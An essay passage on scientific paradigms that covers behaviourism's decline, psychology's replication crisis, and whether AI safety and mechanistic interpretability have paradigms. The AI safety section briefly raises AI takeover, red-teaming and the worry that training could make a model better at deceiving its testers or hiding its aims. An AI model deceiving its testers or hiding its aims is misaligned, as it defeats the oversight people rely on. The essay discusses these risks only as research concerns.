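Behaviourism's share of citations may have fallen because behaviourists changed their minds, retired without successors, or formed a separate specialty. The first two would support replacement and the third would be closer to specialisation or fragmentation, but a table of citation shares would look much the same in each case.

Some behaviourists became cognitive psychologists. Miller and Benton Underwood appear in the behaviourist cluster in 1946–50 and later among the leading cognitive psychologists. William Estes, who worked in both styles at different times, switches between clusters depending on the size of the map. Engelen and colleagues found few such boundary figures, but their method would hide many of them, because it puts each author in only one cluster per map. As they point out, grouping papers instead of authors would have separated Estes's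 behaviourist work from his cognitive work.

The two schools also showed signs of separating. In the early 1960s, both relied heavily on the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*. By 1976–80 it had dropped out of the five journals that leading behaviourists cited most, although it was still first for cognitive psychologists. By 1986–90, four of the behaviourists' top five were specialist journals, three of them mainly about animals. Cognitive psychologists had specialist journals too, but the journal they cited most in the 1980s was *Psychological Review*, one of the four flagships. Spear's figure of 2.1 per cent for the specialist cognitive journals therefore understates the school's presence in general psychology.

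Given the drift towards animal journals, part of behaviourism's decline may also be a decline in the share of psychologists who studied animals. Papers on how pigeons respond to rewards would share few references with papers on how students remember word lists, even if their authors held the same theory.

Citation counts also can't settle the historians' argument about continuity. A psychologist who kept running the same kind of experiment but began to cite cognitive authors would still add to cognitive psychology's growth on the maps. Engelen and colleagues accept this limit. They call the change "swift and profound" as a sociological event, but leave open whether psychologists' theories and methods changed as much.

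To find out, someone could take a sample of psychologists who were publishing behaviourist work on human learning in 1960 and read what they published in 1975. If most had adopted cognitive explanations for the problems they were already working on, that would be strong evidence of replacement. If they had kept their old explanations in new journals, the field had split. If they had changed only their vocabulary, Leahey would have the better case.

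## Was psychology's replication crisis the start of a revolution?

Cognitive psychologists kept most of the behaviourists' rules for running experiments. In the 2010s many psychologists lost confidence in how their field had been applying them, because repeated studies often failed to reproduce published results. Some reformers call the changes that followed a "credibility revolution".

### One hundred replications

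*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) provides the best-known evidence. Its 270 authors completed 100 replications of studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, one covering all of psychology, one social psychology and one cognitive psychology. Each team chose an article from a small batch and usually repeated its last experiment. Before collecting data, the team picked one key result to test, asked the original authors to comment on the plan, and registered the plan publicly.

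Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. In the original articles, 97 of the 100 results counted as significant. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have been significant too, but only 35 (36 per cent) were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

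The success rate depends on the definition of success. The teams judged that 39 per cent of the results had replicated. When the researchers pooled the original results with the new ones, 68 per cent of the effects were significant, but this figure is probably too high because any exaggeration in the original results carries over into it. The success rate was 50 per cent in cognitive psychology and 25 per cent in social psychology. This may be partly because cognitive psychologists more often test each person under every condition, which makes effects easier to detect.

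Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test of significance, 49 per cent of the papers replicated. The rate for psychology was also 49 per cent, but it comes from only 58 papers, so the improvement on 36 per cent could be due to chance or to the choice of studies.

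### Small samples and flexible analysis

A field can produce many unrepeatable results without any fraud. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.2. In a study of 56 people, about the size of a typical original study, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of this size will overstate the correlation. Most replications of the same size will then fail, even though the effect is real.

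Flexible analysis makes this worse. A researcher might drop some participants or switch to another outcome, then report whichever analysis worked. If there is no effect and the researcher tries ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5 per cent.

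The results of the 100 replications fit this explanation. Among original results with a p value below 0.001, 63 per cent replicated, compared with two of the 11 with a p value above 0.04. The researchers' experience made little difference. The Open Science Collaboration did not treat every failure as proof that the original was wrong, since a change in participants or setting can also change a result.

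### A revolution in standards

Reformers proposed remedies for both problems. In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, so readers can tell which analyses they added later. Sharing data lets others check the results, and larger samples make real effects easier to detect.

Nosek and colleagues (2022) write in *Replicability, robustness, and reproducibility in psychological science* that people called the 2010s a crisis, a revolution or a renaissance depending on their point of view. Vazire (2018), in *Implications of the Credibility Revolution for Productivity, Creativity, and Progress*, used "credibility revolution" for changes in the standards psychologists use to judge research, including more openness, preregistration, more direct replications, and stronger evidence for strong claims.

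In *The competing narratives of scientific revolution*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) described the crisis in Kuhn's terms. Cases of fraud had given "normal scientists" a false sense of security, because they knew their own data were genuine. Then, after replications failed, people went back to the original papers to look for questionable research practices.

Vazire's claim is easier to defend. Kuhn counted values as part of the disciplinary matrix, and a reviewer who now rejects a study he would have accepted in 2005 has changed his values. But much of the matrix survived. The replication projects relied on significance tests, and Nosek and colleagues point out that methodologists had warned about small samples and publication bias for decades. Even preregistration mostly enforces the old rule that the data must not influence the choice of test, since otherwise the p value is inaccurate.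 Psychologists seem to have begun following their existing rules more strictly, which is a smaller change than replacing them.

### Anomalies for a theory or for a method

It is not obvious which paradigm the failed replications call into question, because the 100 studies tested many unrelated ideas and no single theory predicted their results. But the studies shared a general approach to collecting and reporting evidence, and if that approach had been reliable, far more than 35 of the replications should have succeeded. The failures are therefore a serious anomaly for psychologists' methods, even if they have not overturned any major theory.

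Failed replications threaten individual theories less directly. Rubin (2025) draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory's central assumptions while adjusting others. On this view, a failed replication does not logically refute a theory, and researchers can ignore it for a while or use it to improve the theory. Rubin adds that it is still unclear what replication rate would be acceptable. Chemists were similarly patient about the weight of roasted metals. But patience is harder to justify after several careful attempts have failed, and the Open Science Collaboration thought that such a series may reduce confidence in the original finding.

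Psychology has been in crisis before. *The Recurrence of Fundamental Questions* (2026) compares the replication crisis with arguments in the early twentieth century over whether psychology could be a natural science, and in the 1960s and 1970s over its methods and relevance. These recurring doubts suggest that psychologists mostly set the earlier problems aside or never agreed on foundations. This time they can at least measure the replication rate and see whether it improves.

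### An organised movement

The reforms also look like a social movement. *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* (2025) describes how grassroots groups, often led by methodologists and early-career researchers, helped promote them. *Transformative Outcomes from the Replication Crisis*, a page by FORRT, which produces teaching materials on the reforms, presents the resulting changes in institutions, procedures and communities as positive.

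A movement can bring about a revolution, so this view is compatible with Vazire's. It is a reason to give more weight to what ordinary psychologists do and less to what the reformers call their own work, since campaigners need recruits.

### How far the reforms have spread

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021) checked a random sample of 250 articles by hand for *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*. The team later did the same for 400 articles from 2022. Summarizing the later study, Hardwicke concluded that transparency had increased modestly between 2017 and 2022 but that psychologists still widely neglected it.

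*Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* quotes Hardwicke's team as finding preregistration in 7 per cent of articles and public data in 14 per cent. In a separate survey of psychologists, about half said they had preregistered hypotheses, and about half said they had shared data or code. Both results can be right, because someone who preregistered one study out of twenty could truthfully answer yes, but only one of the twenty articles would count. Supporters of the reforms may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

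Adoption of the reforms varies widely between specialties. In research on false memories, data sharing reached about 75 per cent by 2023, but preregistration only 20 to 25 per cent, according to *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026). *Identifying the 50 most productive researchers in top-tier, broad-scope educational psychology journals* (2026) reports that these researchers had preregistered just eight of their studies from 2017 to 2022, or 1.4 per cent. None was a registered report, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Evidently a researcher could still succeed in that field without adopting the reforms.

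Doctoral students should be among the first to take up a new standard, because they have fewer old habits to give up. The study of transparency in PhD theses found that transparency increased only gradually and varied partly with students' attitudes and how capable they felt of using the new practices. The increase would probably have been faster if the reforms had already become the basis of psychologists' training.

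### Have results changed?

Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined p values in 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024. In every branch of psychology, the typical study had begun to report markedly stronger p values, with more below 0.01 and fewer between 0.01 and 0.05.

A large share of significant p values between 0.01 and 0.05 is a warning sign, because good studies of real effects produce relatively few of them. If there is no effect, all p values are equally likely, so four-fifths of the significant ones will fall in that range. If a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, only about a quarter of its significant results will. A literature full of these weaker p values therefore probably contains many lucky results or selective analyses.

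Psychologists seem to have changed their research as well as their vocabulary. But preregistration probably isn't the main reason p values improved, since they improved in every branch of psychology and many psychologists still don't preregister. Larger samples are a more likely explanation, and researchers may have collected them partly because online recruitment made them cheaper.

*Challenges and opportunities of psychological aging research* (2025) summarises reviews that found preregistered studies had larger samples than other studies but did not report fewer positive findings or smaller effects. This is a little disappointing, because preventing selective analysis should reduce both. Larger samples could keep the number of positive findings up by detecting more real effects, but they would not explain why the effects were no smaller.

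The best test would be to replicate recent studies. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication success by year of publication, but the newest papers they tested date from 2018, too early to judge most of the reforms.

### The case that theory is the real problem

Nielsen (2026) observes that the debate has focused mainly on methods. Some critics think this overlooks the main problem, that psychologists often test vague ideas with poor measures. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* explains that a positive result does not support a theory if the researchers manipulated the wrong thing, nor does a negative result count against it if they failed to measure the right thing.

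The behavioural scientists Davies and Pickett compare two experiments. If baking soda and vinegar do not react, either the laws of chemistry are wrong or someone made a mistake. But if people walk more slowly after seeing words associated with old age, it is hard to say whether the result supports any theory, and even a perfect replication would leave that question open.

The philosopher Feest (2024) argues that the two diagnoses are compatible. This seems right, because a vague theory lets researchers count many different results as successes, and flexible analysis makes such results easy to find.

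The replication projects have not solved the measurement problem. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (2026) examined the Many Labs projects, in which many laboratories repeat the same studies. It found that the original researchers and the replicators rarely reported evidence that their measures were reliable or measured what they were meant to.

### Thousands of new constructs and measures

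In psychology, a construct is something researchers usually infer instead of observing directly, such as job satisfaction. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two American Psychological Association databases covering the past 30 years to study the growth in constructs and in the questionnaires and tasks that measure them. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and use most of the measures very few times. According to figures Davies and Pickett quote from the study, psychologists have published 43,000 new measures since 1993, and 53 per cent of these never appeared outside the paper that introduced them.

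To compare the branches of psychology, the online supplement to *A fragmented field* uses an index called Hill–Shannon diversity:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is measure $i$'s share of all recorded uses, and $D$ is the number of equally popular measures that would give the same diversity. If researchers used four measures equally often, $D$ would be 4. If one measure had 70 per cent of the uses and the other three had 10 per cent each, $D$ would be about 2.6.

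| Branch of psychology | Hill–Shannon diversity |
|---|---|
| All branches | 1,626 |
| Personality and social | 919 |
| Industrial and organisational | 671 |
| Health and clinical | 499 |
| Educational and developmental | 429 |
| Cognitive | 132 |

Cognitive psychology has by far the lowest figure, and it also did better than social psychology in the 2015 replications. But two branches are too few to establish a pattern, and the databases may cover laboratory tasks less fully than questionnaires.

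Anvari and colleagues found no trend towards agreement on constructs or measures, and some trend towards greater fragmentation. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023), found that fragmentation had stayed fairly constant. It used normalised entropy, which shows how evenly researchers use the available measures. The choice of index can affect the apparent trend. If a field went from 100 equally popular measures to 200, normalised entropy would stay at 100 per cent, but $D$ would double.

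The names of measures add to the confusion. Elson and colleagues found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" in one of the databases. Researchers also give the same construct several names. Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2025), in *Read My Lips*, blame this partly on the pursuit of citations, since a paper that introduces a construct can attract thousands of them. Measurement error can also make one construct look like two:

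$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If two scales measure the same thing but each has a reliability of 0.7, they will correlate at only 0.7, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they measure different things. Bowling and colleagues want a temporary halt to new constructs in the psychology of work, where they say the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013. But a running total that includes abandoned constructs can only grow, so the lack of agreement on which ones to use is better evidence of a problem.

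*Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues, 2024) defends the variety of measures. New theories and new groups of people often need new measures, and researchers soon drop most of the poor ones. The many intelligence tests, for example, give largely similar results, which is good evidence that they measure the same thing. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar success in personality research, where constructs such as "prudence", "dependability" and "will to achieve" eventually became part of a single trait, conscientiousness.

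In both examples, psychologists later compared the measures and found that they converged. Anvari and colleagues' results suggest that this is not happening in psychology generally. Counting measures cannot show whether the groups using them ignore each other's findings, as they would in a fragmented field. But the results are evidence against the idea that psychologists are converging on a paradigm, since even those who agree on how to test a claim may not agree on what they are measuring. One way to find out how serious the division is would be to give the same workers all 15 job satisfaction scales. If a well-known finding held for only some of the scales, the next step would be to check whether researchers who used the others took account of this.

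## Is AI safety a field without a paradigm?

AI safety is much younger than psychology, and many of its researchers say it has no paradigm yet. They try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including a loss of human control over systems more capable than people. The largest technical part of the field is AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Some researchers work on alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as people prefer. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, trying to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts and computations. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, and red-teamers attack models to find their weaknesses. Agent foundations researchers study mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

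### What people mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

The claim that AI safety is pre-paradigmatic can mean at least four things, each of which can be true without the others: researchers do not agree on the problem, they do not agree on methods, nobody has produced an achievement that rival groups accept, or the speaker thinks no existing approach is good enough.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a web page about agent foundations, uses "pre-paradigmatic" to mean lacking agreed concepts, theories and methods, but adds that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find less agreement. They distinguish three meanings of an "aligned" system: it reliably does what people ask, its use does not worsen harmful trends in society, or it does not work towards outcomes people would reject, such as an AI takeover. These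 aims can conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods helps against misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable, and perhaps better at deceiving its testers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment is a well-defined problem, because human values may not be stable or identifiable enough.

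Whether there is an agreed problem therefore depends on who belongs to the field. People who worry about an AI takeover agree more than the wider group who use the word "alignment", but even they disagree about what counts as working on the problem. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, said that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). One reply put the number at a few hundred because it included people doing research on current models. The two sides mainly disagree about whether lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, so they also disagree about which results are progress.

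Researchers in some parts of the field agree more on methods. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) refers to a "dominant paradigm" of value and begins its survey with four papers from 2017 to 2022 that each have more than 1,000 citations. Three of the four describe how to train a system on human preferences or feedback. These look like exemplars, since later researchers can apply the same technique to the next model, although wide use does not necessarily make a technique an accepted solution.

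Standards may also differ between approaches. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot sample of ten papers. None of the six on human feedback or mechanistic interpretability tested a method's worst-case performance. Only a few other groups seem to do this kind of testing, though the sample is very small and one person coded the papers.

The fourth meaning is a judgement of quality, and it is not Kuhn's. Chemists who believed in phlogiston had a paradigm even though it was wrong. A researcher who expects every current approach to fail on a superintelligent system may be right, but hundreds of people could still be doing normal science within one of those approaches.

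### Should researchers look for a paradigm?

Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, compared the field with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to compute. A complexity theorist can tell what kind of paper they are reading without knowing who wrote it, because it usually reports one of a few familiar kinds of result, whereas a reader of alignment research has to guess a paper's school of thought from the author's name.

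Shimi nonetheless opposed looking for a single paradigm. A paradigm built around a basic concept such as agency might take decades to mature and never produce anything useful. One built around a fixed definition of the problem might exclude a better definition too early. He preferred to sort research into three kinds of work, each of which could have its own paradigms: defining what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean, exploring what those definitions imply, and solving the problem they describe.

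Some readers doubted that anybody wanted a single paradigm, and Shimi admitted that he had heard people call for one only in private conversations. He also agreed with a comment that his scheme was an attempt to make the field more paradigmatic. The scheme would help readers see where two proposals differ, but it gives supporters of one definition no reason to adopt another.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks people have misunderstood what Kuhn's theory implies for a young field. The researcher John Wentworth had advised people in such a field to spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking to each other. Kwa replied that a group establishes a paradigm by solving problems that its rivals also consider important, not through explanation and compromise. He therefore thinks researchers should find out which problems the other schools care about and work on those with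 their own methods.

Kwa's reading is closer to Kuhn's. Franklin's followers won people over by explaining the Leyden jar, not by stating their assumptions more clearly. But a result like that can only win over rival groups if they already agree on what a solution would look like, and much of the dispute in AI safety is about that.

Another objection is that Kuhn is a poor guide to a field whose aim is to build something safe. He wrote about scientists trying to understand nature, whereas AI safety researchers may share a goal and disagree only about the means. Engineers often have several approaches that all work. Theories of trained neural networks may also turn out to be more like those in biology than those in physics, with few elegant laws.

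This is a fair warning against expecting AI safety to develop like eighteenth-century chemistry. But medicine has a practical goal too, and physicians still changed their framework when they began to locate diseases in particular organs. If Jha and colleagues are right, it is also doubtful that AI safety researchers share a goal. Kuhn's remarks on social science may be more relevant, since AI safety researchers also tend to choose problems because they are important, not because they expect to solve them.

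### Can experiments settle the disagreements?

Nobody has a superintelligent system to experiment on. Two approaches to AI safety may make the same predictions about every current model and differ only about what will happen when models become much more capable. Some researchers conclude that ordinary research will not settle such disagreements, and that people need to examine each approach's assumptions directly, for example by organising teams to attack them.

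Mistakes could also have serious consequences. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops that error correction needs. If an assessment of a system is too optimistic, a company may deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake.

These are good reasons to expect slow agreement, but experiments are still relevant. Geologists could not rerun the movement of the continents either, but they could test their theories against the magnetism of the sea floor. Jha and colleagues suggest similar questions for AI, including whether methods that reduce false statements also improve the abilities a model would need for deception. Researchers with different aims would all have to take a positive result into account, although it would not show that a takeover is likely.

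Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. Quitting a job is good evidence that he really changed his mind. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Yet the article concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If experts can look at the same models and disagree this much about how close a solution is, they probably have no common standard for one.

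### The complaint that research does not add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people does little to speed up existing work. In a field that accumulates results, more people can finish a project sooner, but Soares thought each talented newcomer to alignment tends to start in a new direction.

One reply to Soares is that his description fits only part of the field. Several groups work on mechanistic interpretability and on scalable oversight, and both areas have grown. If someone has spent years on an approach without persuading anyone to join, the approach may be unproductive. Soares would probably answer that the areas where work accumulates are not the ones that matter most, so the two sides would still disagree about what counts as progress.

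Others blame the culture of the online forums where much alignment research appears. Authors there can gain more approval by inventing a formalism or criticising someone else's than by extending an earlier result. Journal reviewers would normally make them build on existing work. If this is right, better incentives might help even before anyone finds a paradigm.

Separate attempts can also be useful if one of them succeeds. Suppose the value of research directions follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 directions will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 about 2.2, so quadrupling the number gains fairly little. But suppose a few directions are worth far more than the rest, as in a Pareto distribution. For large $n$, the expected value of the best of $n$ directions then grows roughly as

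$$n^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that the values are more unequal. If $\alpha = 2$, four times as many directions double the value of the best one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the gain becomes almost proportional to the number of directions.

This is a reasonable defence of variety, but it has two limits. Each direction may need years of work, and adding people to other directions cannot shorten that time. The field must also recognise the best direction when somebody finds it, and researchers without common standards may fail to do so.

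### Safety and ethics in publication data

The large publication studies of AI safety mostly compare it with AI ethics, which examines harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Some ethics researchers argue that a focus on future catastrophes diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics reply that its calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering.

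Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this division in co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They called a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one field, and classified authors the same way, using all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. They report that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined people in the same group.

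That figure probably exaggerates the division, because the definitions make a direct link between the two pure groups impossible. Anyone who writes a paper with a pure safety author has written at least one safety paper, so they are either pure safety or mixed. The overall figure is also higher than those for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent), perhaps because it includes links between two mixed authors, which are weak evidence about a split between safety and ethics.

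Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. This suggests a real but modest separation. Jha and colleagues cite the study as evidence about citations, but two groups can use each other's results without writing a paper together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. By these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them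 and 32 attacked the other field's position. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot measure motive. A paper on making image classifiers more robust would count as disengaged even if its author had no reason to mention ethics. Most papers in virology and bacteriology might also look disengaged. The researchers scored 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check.

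### Specialisation in some places, fragmentation in others

AI safety and AI ethics also accept different kinds of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. A paper could count under more than one kind of method or evidence in this table.

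| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The fields often have different problems, so one would expect them to use different evidence. A study of working conditions among people who label data does not compete with a study of how a robot explores its surroundings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about a fifth of the disengaged papers were about robustness against errors and attacks, but none of the 59 papers connecting the fields were, which looks like specialisation.

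Fragmentation may better describe the problems AI safety and AI ethics share. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to test whether a benchmark measures what it should, and how to give a system the right values. According to Silva, several papers have found that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. These findings matter to anyone who counts such methods as safety improvements, but they appeared as ethics research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the abstract.

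Part of this contrast comes from the classification. Silva classified work on social bias as ethics unless its main concern was the safety of highly capable systems, so a safety researcher who studied racial bias would often have counted as an ethics researcher. Abstracts also leave out a lot. A better test would check whether later safety papers on toxicity filters cite the findings, test for the same harm or change the method.

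Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks and joint conference tracks to bring the two fields together. Jha and colleagues think such proposals are premature because nobody has shown that the fields' aims are compatible. Shared benchmarks could still help test this, since researchers could see whether a method that improves one field's scores worsens the other's.

### Pre-paradigmatic or fragmented?

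The division between safety and ethics does not settle whether AI safety itself is pre-paradigmatic. One reason to use the term is that supporters of rival approaches argue directly about the field's foundations and expect the answer to matter to everyone, as the early electrical schools did. Another is that no approach has an achievement that the others accept as solving the central problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. But arguments on forums are a biased sample of the field, because researchers who ignore the other approaches do not take part.

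Much of the field already has enough agreement for steady work, which counts against the term. In Silva's sample, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 per cent of safety papers. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) suggest that people can agree on which research is promising without agreeing on what the danger is. Many respondents feared a takeover by unaligned AI, while some emphasised extreme inequality or a collapse of human institutions. Respondents were most enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outward behaviour and research on governance. The field may fit Masterman's category of a science with several paradigms better than that of a science with none, especially if interpretability has a paradigm, as some of its researchers believe.

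Older approaches have not necessarily disappeared. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. The number of agent foundations papers went from about six to about eight. Conference papers are also a poor measure of an approach whose supporters often publish on forums.

None of these three publication studies measured whether the approaches within AI safety use each other's results. Someone could choose a question that researchers from several approaches claim to answer, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, and track citations between interpretability researchers, red-teamers and theorists over several years. They would also have to read the papers to see whether anyone had changed an experiment in response. It would also help to track whether doctoral students move between approaches. If students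 move freely and later papers use results from several approaches, the groups may still converge. If each group trains its own students and cites mainly itself for another decade, the field would be better described as fragmented.

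## Two claims of paradigm change in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers think their field already has paradigms and that one of them has changed or soon will. In 2025 Lee Sharkey, who works on mechanistic interpretability at the company Goodfire, argued that interpretability had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense, and he hoped a new paradigm would replace the current one. In 2026 Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that a "pragmatic" kind of alignment research had displaced earlier conceptual work and lowered the field's standards, a change he regretted.

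### A paradigm inherited from neuroscience

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, taken from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. Interpretability researchers adopted the ideas that networks represent things, that one representation can spread across many neurons, and that networks build abstract concepts from simpler ones.

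Interpretability researchers also adopted methods from neuroscience. To find out what an artificial neuron does, they look for the inputs that activate it most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. They switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning brain tissue. The two fields even have similar standards for what is worth reporting. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

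A commenter with a background in neuroscience doubted that the resemblance is this deep. Many of the shared ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers worked more closely together, so they don't come from neuroscience alone. Switching something off to see what happens is also about the most basic experiment in any science.

Sharkey concedes that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic depends on which field one treats as its parent. He would accept that label if one sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning, where its supporters have had to fight for recognition and build up an agreed set of facts. This makes the claim about inheritance hard to test, but his account of what interpretability researchers did after 2012 is easier to check.

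### From neurons to features

Sharkey divides that history into two smaller paradigms, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some deep learning researchers doubted that anyone could find meaningful structure inside a neural network, so documenting such structure counted as a contribution. By the end of the wave, researchers regarded "features", such as a curve or a dog's head, as the basic units of a network and often looked for them in individual neurons.

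They ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, researchers can't tell from its activity which of them the network has detected. By 2018 Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, was stressing that this was a serious obstacle.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

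$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first number in each pair is the activity of the first neuron, which responds to all three features. The network can still distinguish the features by multiplying its current activity by each feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results to get a score. If only $f_1$ is present, $f_1$ scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which the network can discard. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together, each scores only 0.5. If all three occur with equal strength, they cancel out and every score is 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

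In 2022 a team led by Nelson Elhage published an influential study of superposition in toy networks, and other researchers soon had a practical way of trying to undo it. Sparse dictionary learning, the main method of Sharkey's second wave, rewrites a network's activity $x$ as a mixture of a few entries from a long list of directions, $d_i$. A computer searches for directions of length 1, and for strengths $a_i$ that are never negative, that make this total as small as possible across many inputs:

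$$\left\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first part measures how much the mixture differs from the activity. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry will have one clear meaning.

As a side effect, the penalty makes measured feature strengths too low. If an input contains a single feature of strength $c$, and the dictionary has an entry for it, the total is smallest when $a = c - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.9. Several groups published corrections for this "shrinkage". This looks like normal science, because they treated the problem as a puzzle to solve within the method rather than a reason to abandon it.

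The move from neurons to dictionaries resembles a small paradigm replacement. It addressed a problem that leading researchers of the first wave had already called important, and Olah's team at Anthropic worked in both styles. But neuroscientists had used sparse dictionaries since the 1990s, and Sharkey places both waves within one larger paradigm. The new method's success was also less certain than it looked. People could interpret many dictionary entries, but a method that only grouped similar inputs would also produce interpretable entries, whether or not the network used them.

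### The anomalies

Sharkey lists several problems that sparse dictionaries have not solved, or that researchers have solved only in ways that conflict with each other:

1. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
2. Some features seem to need more than one direction. A network may arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and it is unclear how to find such features in general or where one ends and the next begins.
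3. Features lie in regular patterns relative to each other, and the theory does not explain why.
4. A small dictionary misses some features, but the entries in a large one often turn out to be mixtures of simpler ones.
5. As a dictionary grows, one entry may split into several. A specific entry may also absorb part of a general one, so that an entry for words beginning with S stops responding to "snake" because another entry now covers snakes.
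6. It is unclear what it means for a single representation to extend across several layers or components of a network.
7. Attempts to use dictionary entries for practical tasks have had mixed results.

The missing definition is less damaging than it sounds, because biologists did excellent work on genes long before they knew what genes were made of. Splitting and absorption are more worrying. If the list of features changes with the size of the dictionary, a researcher can't be sure that any one list describes the network.

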